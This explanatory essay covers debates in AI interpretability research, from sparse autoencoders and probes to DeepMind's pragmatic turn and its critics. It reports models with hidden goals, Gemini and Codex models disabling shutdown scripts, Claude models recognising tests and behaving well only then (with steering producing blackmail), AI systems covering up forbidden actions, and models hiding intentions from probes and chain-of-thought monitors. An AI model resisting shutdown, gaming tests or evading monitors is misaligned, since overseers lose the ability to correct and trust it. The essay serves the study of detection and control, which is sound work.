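| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain when added to the standard methods |
| Unbalanced data | Between 5% and 95% of examples had the answer "yes" | No average gain when added to the standard methods |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain over logistic regression, a standard linear probe |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with changes such as a new language, or cartoon characters instead of historical figures | Often worse than logistic regression |

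The main results came from Gemma 2, and the researchers repeated the core tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. A follow-up post by Kantamneni and Engels, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* (2025), describes how they kept finding promising results that disappeared when they tried harder to beat them. For example, their probes normally read the activations at the last word of a text. Letting SAE probes use the whole text raised the share of datasets on which they won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the standard method could use the whole text too. They also found no significant improvement from newer SAE designs, even though these rebuilt activations more accurately.

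Readers of that post reasonably objected that the study took all its activations from one layer of the model. A concept spread over many features in that layer might be a single feature in another. An ordinary probe can combine information from all of those features, but an SAE probe limited to a few can't. One reply was that this did favour ordinary probes somewhat, but probably didn't make much difference.

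Smith and colleagues did not think their own experiment was enough to justify a change of direction. They gave more weight to the pattern across several projects, including negative results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge from models. They argued that clear wins should have been easier to find if SAEs were the breakthrough many had hoped for. Other researchers have since contested the steering result and reported that SAEs can beat simple methods. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were setting aside fundamental research on SAEs for now, and their wider strategy changed afterwards.

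### Finding something nobody was looking for

In all these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this kind of work, in which researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of a network that represent it, from reverse engineering, in which they start with the parts and try to work out what those parts do. SAEs are designed for reverse engineering, and their best results come from problems where nobody knows the answer in advance.

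The most impressive example is Anthropic's auditing game. As Nanda described it to 80,000 Hours, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and had several teams, some with an SAE and some without, compete to find it. Most teams eventually found the goal, but one with an SAE won. Its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so the colleagues formed their own team, which did less well.

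Nanda considers this an example for the whole field, because safety researchers may one day have to discover an unknown goal in a real system. Success at this task is much better evidence that a tool is useful than a feature that only looks interpretable. But with only a handful of teams competing, we can't separate the value of the tool from the skill of the people using it. In a simpler study that Nanda supervised, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, and so did other methods, including some that didn't use the model's internals.

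SAEs have also done well at suggesting explanations for patterns in data. Nanda cited a study that used them to study questions such as why readers click on some headlines and not others. Social scientists already had methods and benchmarks for this, and the SAEs gave better results faster and at lower cost.

Smith and colleagues had a small success of this kind during the work that led to their negative result. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because the harmful examples in their data were all instructions, never questions. They fixed the data before running the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the test slightly understated the SAE's usefulness. An SAE feature similarly led Kantamneni and colleagues to ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct in a well-known grammar dataset. They later found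 the same errors with an ordinary probe, but said the SAE had made the work considerably easier.

A single investigation can involve both kinds of task. An SAE may first suggest that a model is representing something unexpected. Once researchers know what it is, they can collect examples and train a probe, which will probably detect it more accurately and use far less compute. Deception could belong to either category. Nanda said researchers may already know well enough what to look for, or models may represent it in some messier way that only a tool like an SAE would reveal.

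He has complained that people took the March 2025 post to mean that SAEs don't work, though he admits he wrote it a little provocatively. He thought SAEs were a fairly useful tool that had received too much of the field's attention. The evidence since then gives little reason to make them the field's main focus again. Researchers still develop and use SAEs in 2026, but even for exploration they now have an alternative, since the recent work on single neurons suggests that people can interpret much of a model without training an SAE first.

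## From full understanding to practical use

In July 2025, four months after his team set SAE research aside, Nanda recorded a long interview with 80,000 Hours, released that September. He summed up his career so far as a move from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He now saw a high chance that interpretability would be a moderate success, whereas he had once seen a low chance of an enormous one.

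Nanda still thought it had been worth trying to understand models fully. Chris Olah's work on image models had found neurons that detected curves, and Nanda's own modular addition network had learned an algorithm he found beautiful. These results suggested that researchers might eventually understand everything important in a model. But larger models were messy in many different ways, and by 2025 he saw no realistic prospect of understanding one well enough to guarantee that it wasn't deceiving anyone.

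Nanda now compares the field to biology. Neither evolution nor the training of a network favors results that people can understand, but biologists still achieve a great deal without a complete account of any organism.

### Why looking inside gives no guarantee

In 2023 Nanda thought that people would eventually have to look inside a model to find out whether it was deceptive. In May 2025 he argued against relying on this method in a personal essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written in response to an article by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. When he reread the article, he found that it made a weaker claim than he had thought, so he changed the essay's framing and added that he used to believe the stronger claim himself.

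Nanda still accepts that a clever enough model can fool behavioural tests, but he says it is a mistake to hold those tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers learn something important if they find a mechanism for deception, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it. Nobody knows how much of the model they would need to understand to rule out deception.

Interpretability tools are likely to miss deception in a model for several reasons. The tools are inaccurate, and researchers have no record of what the model is computing to check the results against. Models also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part, but he couldn't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

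To get round the problem, one reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. One commenter replied that this was far off, since they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered. Another doubted that 99.9% would be enough, because many parts that make sense individually could still combine into something nobody expected.

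Nanda doesn't think any other method offers a guarantee, which he told 80,000 Hours would be like guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you. He was pessimistic about any kind of reliable safeguard for superintelligence, but thought imperfect ones could do a lot of good with the less capable but still dangerous systems that would come first. He therefore wanted several layers of checks that fail in different ways.

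For example, suppose a probe misses 10% of dangerous actions, and so does a second AI that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. An action is caught if either one flags it, so 1% of dangerous actions get past both if their misses are independent, but 10% do if they miss the same ones.

How engineers connect the layers also matters. Nanda suggested running a cheap probe on everything and using the expensive check only when the probe fires. This saves money and removes false alarms, but the expensive check never runs on what the probe misses. In the example, 19% of dangerous actions would get through, so the probe would have to fire much more readily than if it were used alone.

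Nanda was least confident about the distant future. He said he couldn't reason about what thousands of AI researchers working on interpretability might discover, and he thought such AIs could well exist before superintelligence.

### Choosing problems and measuring progress

In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and six colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at DeepMind had changed its work. Their approach begins with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them.

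The models that matter most for this goal don't exist yet, so the researchers need a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for the real one. A proxy task is much like a downstream task, but it must also connect to a larger safety goal. The researchers ask whether success at the task would make them think they were closer to that goal, and if not, they look for another task.

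They drew this lesson partly from their own work on SAEs. They had wanted to know whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, and looking back, they thought that six months of measuring how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations had taught them little about that.

A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss every carefully planned deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method might succeed at the task without serving the goal.

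When choosing problems, the team also considers what interpretability researchers are unusually good at, such as working with activations or investigating one strange behaviour in depth. It doesn't much care whether the result counts as interpretability.

Once researchers have a task, they should try the simplest methods first. The team's example is a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before the model could finish. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, so they ended the investigation without examining its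 activations.

The explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the clearer instruction. Nanda's team speculated that models specialised in coding treat the script as another problem to solve.

The team's researchers can still follow their curiosity, but only for a limited time. They pick a subject likely to matter for future systems and explore it freely, ideally for about two weeks. Then they have to find a test of what they think they have learned. The test can't rely only on interpretability's own concepts, so finding a feature that looks meaningful isn't enough.

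One project Nanda supervised compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it was made from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

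### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before releasing the model, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition by steering:

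1. They took a pair of prompts that differed in whether the situation seemed to be a test, and recorded the model's activations for each.
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, which gave a direction for test awareness.
3. They subtracted that direction from the activations while the model took the alignment tests.

When researchers partly suppressed Sonnet's awareness, it behaved badly about 8% of the time. They used a direction from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs didn't find a better one. Nanda made the example central to a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), because the researchers had fixed a failing safety test with only a partial understanding of the model.

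The 8% figure may not reflect reduced test awareness alone, because a steering direction can contain more than its intended concept. For example, one number in the activations might track test awareness and another might track caution. If the test prompt gives (3, 2) and the ordinary prompt gives (1, 1), the steering direction is the difference, (2, 1). Subtracting it from a new activation of (4, 3) leaves (2, 2). The model is now less aware of the test but also less cautious, and the lost caution could be why it misbehaves.

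Nanda and his coauthors raised this possibility but didn't think it explained the Sonnet result. However, they also reported that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail in a test scenario. Those directions may have left the model still able to recognize tests, or the directions that did lead to blackmail may have changed something else as well. The experiment showed that the original 0% couldn't be trusted, but it didn't establish how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use.

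The work by Lindsey's group also doesn't fit neatly into the team's recipe. The group began by wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. The DeepMind researchers replied that his group was likely to stumble on something interesting because it had unusually good judgement and early access to new models. They didn't expect most researchers to have those advantages.

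Steering also requires someone to suspect the problem first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method without this requirement. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The two copies are trained together to make the rebuilt activation match the original. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

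The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That improves on Anthropic's earlier auditing game, in which teams had a dataset containing a few obviously suspicious documents. Nanda and his coauthors had complained that some winning solutions in that game amounted to a fancy search. The new method is complicated, but it has passed the kind of test Nanda and his coauthors asked for.

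### The defence of curiosity

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chose its problems. In a comment on the post, he argued that people who think about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years tend to avoid the open-ended work that leads to important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

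Nanda's team credits Rohin Shah with being right about many of these points long before they were. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Many people also believe that such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Nanda apparently wrote the next reply, in which he agreed and said he didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. He added that searching for a major new paradigm might reduce the risk even more or might just waste a lot of time.

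The disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Ngo said he didn't believe that everyone would die unless people first understood intelligence in depth. But he wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental and that would let people know in advance whether it had succeeded. Otherwise, he thought, they would be relying on luck. Shah thought that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of it beforehand.

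Ngo's examples are less helpful for deciding what a researcher should do now. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and the examples leave out equally curious people who found nothing. Nanda and his coauthors make a similar point when they say that persevering with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. They concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and say their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But they claim the field already has too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They offer little evidence for this beyond their own impression.

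David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, answered the post with *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). It recounts how Galileo improved the telescope and used it to show the Venetian senate distant ships, for which the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, and that researchers should take it even if the answers have no application.

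A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the story. The new version is fairly close to what the DeepMind team allows, because Galileo had an important question and an instrument that could help answer it. The remaining disagreements are whether the question has to concern safety and how long a researcher may go without results.

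Bau also doubts that catching deceptive models is interpretability's most important job. He would put more effort into helping people learn from AI, and recommends a study in which researchers taught chess grandmasters a concept they had extracted from DeepMind's AlphaZero. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the same study was one of his two favourite successes in the field, though he knew of no other case in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model.

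### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme four days after the DeepMind post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. First, a detailed view of a network can quickly distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, much as a debugger shows a programmer what they could only guess from a few printed messages. Second, future systems will probably be very different from today's, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working.

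Gao argues that ambitious work does have a good way of measuring progress. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to predict the feature's activations, replace the real values in the model with those predictions and see how much performance suffers. They can also disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Gao admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker measures for now.

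His evidence of progress is a comparison with a well-known circuit from 2022. The circuit lets a small language model work out that "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". It contains more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and leaves out the layers of neurons. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

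That is a huge simplification, but the group got it by training new models with very few connections, not by simplifying the circuits of an existing model. Even in the new models, a random neuron is generally much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. Gao hopes the work could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that this would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

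One commenter argued that full understanding was impossible even in principle. The world is extremely detailed, a model learns much of that detail, and no person can keep it all in mind. Asking one question at a time wouldn't help, because a complete answer would still have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would settle for answers that were merely much more reliable, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious.

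Another commenter gave a possibly better reason to continue some ambitious work. Suppose a company uses a probe to detect bad intentions and then trains the model until the probe stops firing. The model may have learned to hide the intentions from the probe. Developers who understand where the intentions come from might be able to remove the cause. Nanda's position allows for such work. He and his coauthors call complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and say they would welcome a complex method from that programme if it worked on a real task.

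### Readable neurons and harder-to-monitor models

In 2025, Nanda's team listed superposition first among the obstacles to full understanding. The neuron studies of late 2026 make that obstacle look smaller. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's neurons directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments. Cammarata trained image networks that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of packing unrelated concepts together. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with trillions of weights.

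If this is right, one of Nanda's reasons for retreating was weaker than it seemed. But it doesn't bring back the hope of a guarantee, because Nanda's argument about deception was about the part of a model that is still unexplained. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B are still not understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, so that is between 65,000 and 130,000 sides.

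Even with readable neurons, other obstacles on the team's list remain. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, choosing each word partly at random, and use outside tools along the way. A researcher could know what every neuron responds to and still not know why a model made a particular decision after an hour of reasoning and tool use.

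Anthropic's interpretability team, long the main centre of the ambitious programme, has meanwhile moved closer to Nanda's position. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic research on how models think and how training shapes them. The announcement is only partly independent support for Nanda, because Lindsey led the steering work that Nanda's team had used as its main example and had commented on a draft of their post.

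Lindsey's reasons also differ. Nanda's team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, while Lindsey stresses how much safety work now needs interpretability. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

The models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought was one of the simple methods that Nanda's team recommended trying first, and it had explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown. A reader of Nanda's deception essay had warned in 2025 that chain-of-thought monitoring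 might well fail on the systems people would most want to control.
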